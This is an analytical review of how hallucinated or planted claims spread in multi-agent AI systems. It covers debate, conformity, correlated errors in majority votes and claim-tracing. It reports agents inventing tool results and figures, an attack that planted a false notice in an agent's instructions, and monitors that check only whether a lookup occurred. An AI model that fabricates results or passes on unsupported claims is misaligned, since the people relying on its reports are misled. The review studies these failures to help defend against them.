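The defence gives less weight to agents with many false claims, checks claims externally and disconnects any agent whose error rate passes a threshold. During attacks, it reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. External checking contributed most, reducing the share to 8.9% on its own. In a sample of 1,000 claims, the automated checker agreed with human annotators 92.7% of the time. The benefit depends on the checker's accuracy, and it disappeared when Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of the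 checker's verdicts.

The defence also lowered the reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81, which should mean that false claims die out. Yet the final share of false claims was 1.08 times the share in the first round. The share fell (to 0.94 times) only with a stricter threshold, which disconnected almost two of the six agents on average. The reproduction number is also doubtful because the paper gives 0.34 for a single agent, which has no other agent to pass a claim to, and lists the value without attacks as 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another. The share of false claims without attacks also differs between tables (0.6% or 1.8%). The direction of the results is more believable than the exact figures.

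### When a false claim fades

A model can remove a false claim only if its task allows changes. The models in *Hallucination Cascade* could rewrite everything, whereas Zeng's models had to repeat every fact, including the wrong name. But models that were free to revise also deleted true details from the news article and added an explosion to the story about the lorry. To remove mainly false claims, a model needs a way to tell them from true ones.

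A model can sometimes use its own knowledge to correct a mistake in the text it receives. It may know how photosynthesis works, but it cannot know who owns a fictional work ticket. A model can also test what it is told. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues in which people in chains of eight took turns playing an unfamiliar video game. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next. The chains improved almost as much as individuals with unlimited lives. Each player could try out the advice in the game, which probably helped weed out bad advice.

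The authority behind a claim also matters. The notice that Xie and colleagues planted was part of the first agent's instructions, the other agents could not check it from memory, and most of them had to build on earlier work rather than rewrite it. All three conditions favoured the claim's spread, and none of the rewriting studies varied them separately.

The invented figure of 1,240 bus registrations would probably remain, because the analyst needs a figure to calculate growth and does not have the true one. A fourth agent added to polish the report would do little to correct this, because it would have no more information about the registry than the writer has.

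## Debate between agents

Unlike the models in a rewriting chain, agents in a *multi-agent debate* can challenge one another's answers. Each agent first answers a question alone, then reads other agents' answers and writes a new one. Usually every agent reads every other agent's answer, which makes the debate a mesh. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote or a judge decides the final answer.

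Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). As Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) explain in *M3MAD-Bench*, the method relies on discussion and redundancy to reduce random hallucinations. If three agents each make up a figure for last year's electric bus registrations, the figures will probably differ, and the disagreement shows that something is wrong.

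The warning fails if the agents all make the same error from the start, which the next section discusses, or if they come to agree merely because they have read each other's answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) follow Du's prompt, telling each agent to examine all the solutions but also to use the other agents' reasoning "as additional advice".

### A vote, a debate and time alone

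An agent may improve its answer on a second attempt even if it reads nothing new. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore compared majority votes among three agents on their first answers, after three rounds of debate, and after three rounds of *reflection*, in which each agent reread only its own answer.

Each group consisted of three copies of the same open model, with 8 to 10 billion parameters. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and safety. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer.

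| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, first vote → debate | 88.0% → 89.2% | 77.3% → 77.8% | up 1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, reflection → debate | 6.6% → 9.8% | 11.8% → 19.2% | up 3.6 points |
| Equivalent number of independent voters, reflection → debate | 1.31 → 1.07 | 1.62 → 1.07 | 1.27 → 1.07 |

Debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the models, and Llama's smaller gain is within the margin of error. Unanimous wrong answers became more common for all three models. The last row of the table shows how often the agents were right or wrong together, counting three agents as three voters if their errors are unrelated and as one if they always succeed or fail together.

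After debate, groups of Qwen agents chose the wrong answer on 10.8% of the questions and were unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so no agent dissented in about nine out of ten errors. The agents mostly stopped disagreeing without correcting their errors, which left little of the disagreement that was supposed to reveal them.

Correct answers also become unanimous more often after debate. In a longer test with Qwen, 99.3% of groups were unanimous after 12 rounds of debate, and 13.7% were unanimously wrong. With reflection, the figures were 83.6% and 8.8%. Dividing the second figure by the first in each case suggests that a unanimous answer was wrong about 14% of the time after debate and 11% after reflection, though this is a rough estimate because the unanimity figures include questions without a reference answer. The larger problem is that when nearly every group is unanimous, unanimity no longer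 helps distinguish reliable answers from doubtful ones.

Batra and colleagues excluded questions where their software could not read an agent's answer. Unreadable answers would count as wrong and were most common in the first round, so including them would have raised debate's apparent gain to about three points. Some reference answers are expected behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request, but unanimous errors also rose on the knowledge and reasoning questions, from 6.7% to 9.5% with Qwen and from 11.0% to 22.9% with Llama.

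### Following the majority

*Conformity* means adopting an answer because others hold it. Researchers can see an agent change its answer, but they have to infer whether conformity was the reason.

In Batra and colleagues' experiment, groups that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. With Qwen, the share was 76% whether the group ended up right or wrong. When Qwen's initial majority was wrong, all three agents ended up giving that wrong answer in 76% of cases after debate, compared with 54% after reflection.

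In the 12-round debates, between 70% and 90% of groups changed no answers after the first exchange. By the end, at least 94% of initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% after reflection. When the shared answer was wrong, the result was a lasting false consensus.

The researchers also took agents that changed their answers and made each one answer right after reading the other agents' messages, before it had written any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agent already gave its new answer. Among agents that changed their answers during reflection, the figure was 13% to 35%. An agent's argument for changing its mind may therefore come after the decision, so it is poor evidence that the agent checked anything.

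With Qwen, the reasoning in another agent's message shifted an agent's decision about twice as much as the stated answer did, so the agents were not simply copying one another's answers. A passage also had more influence when the researchers labelled it as the agent's own earlier response. This could matter for agents with a memory, such as those in AI Village, because an agent that writes down another agent's claim later reads it as its own note.

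Wynn and colleagues ran debates within teams of three agents, using ten combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Overall, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On commonsense questions, all ten teams did worse after debate than in a vote on their first answers.

The researchers then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer, but gave them no new way to check their answers. The promised payoff did not significantly reduce how often agents changed right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases they did so more often.

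Correct agents giving in to a wrong consensus may still explain only a minority of failures. Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's false assumptions, which the researchers call "collective delusion". In another 17, a correct answer came up but did not become the final answer. In the remaining 18, either correct agents gave in or the debate deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems.

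Li and colleagues do not report how well different people would agree on these categories. They also did not rerun the 100 questions without discussion, so it is unknown how many of the groups would have been wrong anyway.

### Debate against self-correction

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave teams of ten identical agents three rounds to solve difficult problems from GSM-Hard, a set of maths word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which covers subjects such as college physics and formal logic. In one condition the agents debated, and in another each revised its own answer alone. In a third, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of a longer prompt with no relevant content.

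| Test | Model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

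In the first row, debate more than doubled Qwen's score compared with a single answer, but so did self-correction. The extra attempts and the vote among ten agents are enough to explain the gain, which could easily be credited to debate by mistake.

In four of the six comparisons, debate did significantly worse than the better of the two controls. The Llama results were inconclusive. Ministral's small loss on MMLU-Hard is less certain than its p-value of 0.002 suggests, because it comes from three runs on the same 100 questions. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mainly because every agent had to read the others' reasoning.

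Conformity does not explain all the losses from debate. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading other agents' work, but they did not converge on one answer. After debate, 42.3% of agents gave the most common answer, compared with 55.2% after self-correction. Reading unrelated reasoning accounted for 17.0 of the 27.6 points Ministral lost in debate, so much of the loss probably came from the longer prompt.

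Qwen's results look more like conformity. On GSM-Hard, agreement was 83.5% after debate and 73.0% after self-correction, and agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 73.4% of the time. That rate was 69.4% when each agent read only two others instead of nine. The rate also counts agents that adopted an answer because its reasoning was good, so it is an upper limit on conformity.

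Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that voting throws away correct answers. For 69.3% of the questions in MMLU-Hard, at least one Llama agent gave the correct answer, but the team chose it for only 45.0% of the questions. This gap overstates how often an agent had worked out the answer, because with ten agents and four options, one of them will often pick the right letter by luck.

The researchers limit their conclusions to small, identical models without assigned roles. Even so, a test of whether debate helps should compare debating agents with agents that get the same number of attempts working alone.

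### Where debate helps

Li and colleagues found that debate helped more with reasoning than with recall. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 79.8% to 84.2% on a set of maths problems, but only from 76.4% to 77.4% on a general knowledge test. This is plausible, since an agent can check a step in a calculation but cannot work out a date it never learned.

However, a vote among five separate answers achieved most of the maths gain without discussion, reaching 82.8%. Across seven text-based tests, debate beat this kind of vote by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four models and lost by 0.2 with a fifth. These results are close to what Batra and colleagues found.

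A much larger gain in the same study is probably a misprint. Li and colleagues report that debate raised one model's score on visual puzzles from 40.2% to 54.2%. But the average they give for that row of their table is correct only if the second figure is 45.2%.

Batra and colleagues report that Qwen gained 15 points on one group of questions, covering academic subjects and maths. It is unclear whether that gain excludes the unreadable first answers. In the stricter comparison, accuracy on all the knowledge and reasoning questions rose by only 1.1 points, so the 15-point gain is probably inflated.

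Making agents disagree does not solve the problem. In one design that Li and colleagues tested, one agent has to argue against another. With Llama 3.1 8B, this design averaged 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for a single plain answer.

The effect of debate also depends on which models take part. When Wynn and colleagues combined one agent from each of three models, debate raised the team's score from 57.8% to 63.4% on general knowledge and from 86.8% to 90.2% on school maths. In a simple vote, two weak models can outvote a strong one, whereas in a debate they may switch to its answer. But the best of the three models scored 82.6% and 93.2% on its own, higher than the team did with either voting or debate.

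More evenly matched teams may gain more from debate. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on ten-option questions from eight professional fields. Debate followed by a majority vote was more accurate than a vote without debate or a single model reflecting on its answer.

The best results come from limiting what each agent reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a controller that decides after each round whose answers each agent will see and how much randomness the agents use when they write. The controller receives only measures of how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are, and does not judge whether an answer is true. It learns from questions with known answers which choices tend to lead to correct answers.

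On four maths tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.3% with ordinary debate, 65.2% with a majority vote and 72.3% with regulated debate. On four question-answering tests, it averaged 65.5% with ordinary debate, 68.2% with the vote and 73.7% with regulated debate. Regulated debate used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate, but more than twice as many as the vote.

Newer models also benefited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 49.3% on three maths tests after ordinary debate and 62.6% after regulated debate. Wu and colleagues did not report a majority-vote score for that model, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding the harm of ordinary debate. The controller also needs training questions with known answers, which may not exist for the work agents do in a company.

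### When to leave the decision to a person

An *abstention rule* lets a system withhold an answer when support for it is weak. Wang and colleagues apply one after the debate. Each agent gives a probability for every option. The system then averages these probabilities and keeps the options whose average reaches a threshold. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole case.

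Suppose three agents give option A probabilities of 60%, 50% and 70%, and option B 30%, 40% and 20%. All three would vote for A. But the average is 60% for A and 30% for B, so with a threshold of 25% both options remain and a person decides.

The system sets the threshold by running debates on questions with known answers. With 99 such questions, it ranks the average probabilities that the agents gave to the correct answers, from highest to lowest, and takes the 95th as the threshold. If a new question is of the same kind, its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 possible places in this ranking, so it has a 95% chance of reaching the threshold. This procedure, called *split conformal prediction*, guarantees that the correct option is among those kept at least 95% of the time on average. When only one option remains, the chance that it is correct may still be less than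 95%.

When agents in Wang and colleagues' debates initially disagreed on a question, they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer 23.9% of the time. Across all questions, the agents agreed on a wrong answer in 586 cases after the last round. The rule sent 81.9% of these to a person, so the system would have acted on the remaining 106 or so.

That rate has to be weighed against how many correct answers the rule also sends to people, because a system that always asks a person would catch every error. Simpler rules, such as a minimum probability for the top option, caught about as many cases of wrong consensus. The conformal rule adds the guarantee and a shortlist of options. The guarantee holds only if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, so it does not cover a debate that stops as soon as one option remains.

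### Invented tool results in a debate

None of these experiments planted an invented tool result. In most of them, the agents all saw the same question and chose from a fixed list of options, so each could work out the answer again. Agents can't work out a registration count that way, so in the bus example a debate might correct the analyst's arithmetic but leave the invented figure in place.

It is hard to predict whether an invented lookup would win more debates than a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Agents with no figure of their own have little reason to object to another agent's. Detailed reasoning also carried more weight than a bare answer in Batra and colleagues' tests, and a fabricated report can be very detailed, like the invented "spatter index" with its confidence interval. But a multiple-choice question usually forces an agent to pick an option, whereas an agent doing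 ordinary work can say that a figure is unconfirmed or ask to see the log.

Abstention rules are also harder to apply. The version that Wang and colleagues tested needs a list of possible answers, and a number from a registry does not come with one. It also relies on the agents' stated probabilities, so if all the agents have accepted the invented figure and report near certainty, the rule will not detect any uncertainty.

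Disagreement could still reveal an invented figure if several agents tried to look it up separately. Suppose the registry's website is down. One researcher reports the failure, another invents 1,240 and a third invents 1,310. Anyone who compares the reports will see that something is wrong. If the researchers debate first, they may all settle on 1,240, and the analyst will receive the same figure from all three. The system should save and compare their first reports before any of them reads another's. If the reports differ, the agents should query the registry again rather than debate which figure is right.

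## Majority votes when models share errors

A system can ask several agents the same question separately and accept the answer most of them give. The agents can't persuade each other of a false claim, and the others can outvote one that gets it wrong. But separate agents can still make the same mistake if their models learned from the same texts or if the question misleads most of them.

### Three separate checkers

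In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet analysed votes between two options. If the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more reliable than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Suppose three independent checkers each judge a claim correctly 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6% of cases. With five checkers, this rises to 94.2%. But if the three checkers always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one checker.

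The margin of the vote matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for independent voters who are each right with probability p. A majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

If three checkers err independently and each is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a 2–1 majority is also right 80% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. A unanimous vote is right 98.5% of the time. If the checkers always err together, every vote is unanimous and 20 in a hundred are wrong, while someone who assumed independence would expect only 1.5.

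### The effective number of voters

Most groups lie somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the voters always err together. The *effective number of voters* in a group of n is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives this from the variance of the vote, which measures how much the share of correct votes fluctuates from question to question. A correlation of r among n models makes this variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be if they were independent, so their vote fluctuates as much as that of a smaller independent group. Fifteen models with r = 0.5 count as 15/(1 + 14 × 0.5) = 15/8, or about 1.9 independent voters. Adding more models at the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.

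The effective number doesn't determine how accurate the vote will be. Here are two hypothetical groups of three checkers. In both, each checker is right 80% of the time and r is 0.5, so both groups count as 1.5 voters:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrong | 64% | 72% |
| One wrong | 24% | 0% |
| Two wrong | 0% | 24% |
| All three wrong | 12% | 4% |
| Majority right | 88% | 72% |

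In group B, checkers usually make errors in pairs, and the two wrong checkers outvote the third. This makes the majority vote less accurate than a single checker. The only reliable way to measure a vote's accuracy is to test it on questions with known answers.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the CV matched the job description in 1,800 pairs.

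Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance, but they agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Based on the Helm results, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong, compared with about 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate. The CV ratings showed the same pattern.

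When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, wrong answers that matched the first model's counted as correct. This made models weaker than the marker look more accurate than they were.

Some of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such questions exceptional. But as models improve, faulty questions may make up more of their remaining errors, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and correlated errors.

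### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test of 15 models, without internet access, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 90.5%, while a majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3%.

When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers do not explain how they calculated this average. If it includes questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic, it overstates how often models share errors.

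They conclude that majority voting does not help, but that depends on what it is compared with. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so it would help someone who did not know which model was best. Still, if the models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, as much weight as Gemini. A vote among only the strongest models might have done better.

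On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Manrique and colleagues say the group therefore "knows" the answer, although with 15 models and four options, some of those right answers must be luck. Two of the ten hardest questions were about the contents of a 2014 resolution that the researchers had not given the models, so more votes could not make up for the missing document.

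### Votes among newer models

Recent frontier models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point better than the average judge.

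Using models from different companies made little difference. The error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Between frontier models and small open models, it was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of voters, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges did better without them, so extra independence helps little if the added voters are often wrong.

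Each of the three judges made only about 30 errors, so the correlation of 0.56 is imprecise. A mistake in the reference answers would also look like an error that all accurate judges share.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. A vote can't produce the right answer if every voter is wrong, so the questions that all the models miss limit its accuracy. All 67 models missed 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. In a pool of 15 models, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, which made the 15 models equivalent to 2.0 and 2.4 independent voters, respectively.

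On the easier tests, the best single model scored 92.3%. A system that chose a correct answer whenever at least one model gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, but they achieved almost none of this gain. He concludes that, where answers can be checked, combining models rarely beats using the best single model.

Majority voting can still help when models don't share all their errors. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used a majority vote of three methods to classify speakers at city council meetings. The vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of the methods alone. Between 24% and 30% of each method's errors were made by that method alone, so the other two could outvote it in those cases.

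### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output most of the programs produce. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

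Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, under instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Each passed more than 99% of them, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Judging from the test statistic in the paper, this would have happened on about 126 tests if the programs' failures had been independent.

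Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two had checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Another programmer with the same misunderstanding would have added another vote for the wrong output. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such shared failures.

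*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that five agent systems had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was calculating the circle through three points instead of the required smallest circle containing them.

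Voting still helped. When the researchers took the majority output of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. The worst group failed 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which programs in each language failed together. Voting therefore seems to have removed the isolated errors but not the shared ones.

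### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) make a much bolder claim for voting. Their system, from the AI agent company Lyzr, divides a task into small actions and runs each one five times on different models. It groups similar answers and accepts one from the largest group. If the vote is contested, it adds runs, up to 13. They claim this reduces a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million actions, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

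A good argument for voting on small actions is that a task like adding up a column of figures has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so two agents that make a mistake will rarely get the same wrong total. In one example, an agent added a column wrongly and the others outvoted it.

However, the researchers calculated the error rate instead of counting errors. Their appendix uses the formula from the three-checker example, which assumes that errors are independent. For 13 runs, that formula gives about 1.0 error per million, so 3.4 seems to be the target rather than the result.

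The claim is also inconsistent with their own estimate of correlation. They put r at about 0.08 for models from different families and give this formula for correlated errors:

(1 − r) × (error rate if independent) + r × (error rate of one agent).

If the correlation between agents' errors is r = 0.08 and a single agent has a 5% error rate, the majority vote has an error rate of about 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than 1,000 times the 3.4 per million that Patel and colleagues claim. To reach their rate, r would have to be about 0.00005. They also state that a similar vote with 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but at that level their formula gives an error rate of almost 5%, about the same as a single agent's.

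The number of contested votes is another reason for doubt. If each run had an independent 5% chance of error, two or more of the five would err in only 2.3% of actions, but about 11% of votes were contested. Some of these could be due to different wordings of the same answer, and some to difficult actions on which several agents fail.

If all five runs make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous. The system accepts the wrong answer and passes it to later steps as one of its "verified facts". Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share.

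Their figure would be hard to confirm by testing. Even if the system made no errors, it would take about 880,000 checked actions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3.4 per million. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, similarly argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

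### When several agents invent a figure

These experiments mostly tested wrong answers and faulty programs, and fabricated results may be more random. If three researcher agents each invent a figure for bus registrations by picking at random from 500 plausible ones, the chance that any two match is 0.6%. There would almost always be no majority, and the system should report this rather than choose one of the three figures. If the agents all pick at random from the same five round numbers instead, the chance of a match rises to 52%.

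Models can answer very consistently even when they lack the necessary evidence. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine multiple-choice questions about passages but withheld the passages, and asked each question 1,200 times. On three of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. Asking one model repeatedly may therefore produce almost unanimous support for a guess.

When models estimate numbers, part of their error is random and part is shared between models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. Averaging repeated estimates from one model reduced the random variation, because the estimates varied independently. But the models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.83 between models. Averaging across all 15 did not reduce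 this shared error, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of √15, or about 3.9.

Three invented registration figures might therefore all differ and all be too high. A vote that requires an exact match would detect the disagreement, but an average would hide it. A system that groups similar answers, as Lyzr's does, might treat 1,240 and 1,310 as the same answer if the sentences around them were almost the same.

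Different models could invent the same reference more often, because titles in a field tend to combine the same few terms, but none of these studies measured how often they do.

### Asking the source again

Independent voters are little help if they have no relevant evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the researcher invented the figure of 1,240, so the odds that it is genuine are 4 to 1. Three models read the report and judge whether the figure is plausible. Each approves 95% of genuine figures and 90% of invented ones, since most invented figures look plausible too. If all three approve, and their errors are independent, the odds become

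4 × (0.95/0.90)³ ≈ 4.7 to 1,

or about 82%, barely higher than before the vote.

Suppose an agent instead queries the registry again, and the registry returns 1,240. This might happen 95% of the time if the figure is genuine but only 1% of the time if the researcher invented it. The odds that the figure is genuine become 4 × 95 = 380 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. The second query is much more informative than the three votes because its result depends on what is in the registry.

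A system can combine the two methods by voting first and looking for new evidence when the vote is close. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that calls a symbolic verifier, a program that checks logic by fixed rules, when five models split 3–2. This saves effort, but an error that all five models share would never reach the verifier. Checking some unanimous answers as well would be safer, especially those that a lot of later work depends on.

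A second lookup can also repeat the first one's error. If a tool returns only half the rows of a table, as in the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, running it again may return the same half. The totals from the two runs would then match, which would look like confirmation. Where possible, the second lookup should get the data a different way, such as by opening the original file.

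## Documents, evidence and claim records between agents

An agent can query a source again only if it knows which source to query, and the analyst in the bus example has only a sentence that mentions the registry. Developers have tried to give the receiving agent more information. In MetaGPT, agents exchange documents in fixed formats. Anthropic advises subagents to save their work in files and send the orchestrator a reference. Xie and colleagues put software between the agents to split each message into claims and record each one.

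### Requirements, designs and code

*MetaGPT* (2023) introduced the simulated software company that appeared in several experiments discussed earlier. Its agents follow written versions of the standard operating procedures that human companies use. A product manager writes a requirements document, an architect turns it into a design, an engineer writes code from the design, and a tester reviews the result. The agents publish these documents in a shared pool, and each subscribes to the kinds it needs for its role, so none has to follow a long group chat.

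In its abstract, *MetaGPT* attributes inconsistencies in earlier systems to "cascading hallucinations" caused by naively chaining language models together. It argues that its operating procedures let agents verify intermediate results and so reduce errors.

MetaGPT's main tests measured whether the finished code worked. On the first attempt, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of those in MBPP, another set of short problems. GPT-4 alone solved about 67% of the HumanEval problems. In *ablations*, tests that remove or add one part of a system to see what it contributes, letting the agents run their code and repair what failed added 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

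Without that step, MetaGPT would still have solved almost 82% of HumanEval, so the rest of the design may have helped a good deal. But the rest includes extra agents and model calls as well as documents. Another ablation started with a lone engineer and added the other roles. This improved the programs, but each new role added both an agent and a document. These tests did not count invented claims, so they can't show that documents stop a cascade. Many reports also can't be checked by running code, and running a program doesn't reveal whether it uses the wrong number of bus registrations.

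### When a tidy document is wrong

A fixed format makes missing sections easy to notice and lets software confirm that a number field contains a number. But the format is not evidence that the content is true, and it can make an invented result look more reliable. If the researcher writes in a chat that registrations were "maybe around 1,240", the analyst can see the doubt. A table with only columns for year and registrations has no place to record it.

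Later documents can then reinforce the error, as with the outdated notice that MetaGPT's reviewer missed. If the architect writes the design from the requirements and the engineer writes the code from the design, a false data source in the requirements appears in all three documents.

People have the same trouble with finished documents. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report by the consulting firm Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment. The error became known only after a university researcher alerted the media. Such a report may show no sign of the error, because the evidence against the quotation is in the judgment.

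Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "good" will "rubber-stamp" whatever it receives. Some of the reviewers in the MAST traces checked little more than whether code compiled. A useful criterion for the bus report would be that the verifier must check the number against the registry's table, which it would need access to.

### Files instead of summaries

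An orchestrator that reads only its subagents' summaries may lose access to their original work. In an appendix to its 2025 account of its research system, Anthropic compares the problem to a "game of telephone", in which each retelling changes the message. It recommends that subagents store their outputs in an external system and pass "lightweight references" to the lead agent, so that other agents can read the originals instead of repeated summaries. Anthropic considers this especially suitable for code, reports and data visualisations.

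The method also saves tokens, because the lead agent doesn't have to copy long outputs into its context. This matters because the design uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, by Anthropic's count. Anthropic gives no measurements of how much information the files preserve, but the loss from retelling is well documented, as in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment. Anthropic's 2026 guide still describes the orchestrator as a bottleneck where details are "often lost or summarized away" after several handoffs.

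A file can hold a fabricated result as easily as a real one, so its value as evidence depends on who wrote it. If the harness saves the table that the registry returned, the analyst can check the figure of 1,240 against it. If the researcher agent writes a file called "registry results", the analyst has only a longer version of the researcher's message. In Anthropic's description, subagents store "their work", which could mean either kind of file. A filename alone can also suggest contents that aren't there, as with the empty export file in AI Village.

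Someone also has to open the file that a reference points to. Passing references saves tokens partly because the lead agent doesn't read everything, so a claim can look documented when no one has checked it. A shared folder adds another risk. In one pattern in Anthropic's guide, all agents read and write to a common store with no coordinator and see each other's findings immediately, so an invented finding would reach them just as quickly.

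### Read, used and supported

Even when an agent has opened the right file, its claim may have little to do with the contents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separate several relations that people easily run together. They represent a run as a graph that links documents, tool outputs, messages and claims to the steps that produced or used them. Four of their nine relations are the most useful here:

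| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step had the item as input | Read the harness's log |
| Depend-on | The step would have gone differently without the item | Repeat the step without it, or track the flow of information |
| Derive | The new content is a transformation of the item's content | Compare the two contents and how one came from the other |
| Support | The item justifies the claim | Have a person or a model judge the two contents |

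Suppose the registry returns a blank page and the researcher writes 1,240 anyway. The log correctly shows that the researcher used the page, so a monitor that checks only whether the lookup took place would not flag the number, even though nothing on the page supports it.

A claim can also come from real evidence that doesn't support it, as when an agent calculated a revenue total for "all rows" from half a table. Wang and colleagues call this an "attributable hallucination".

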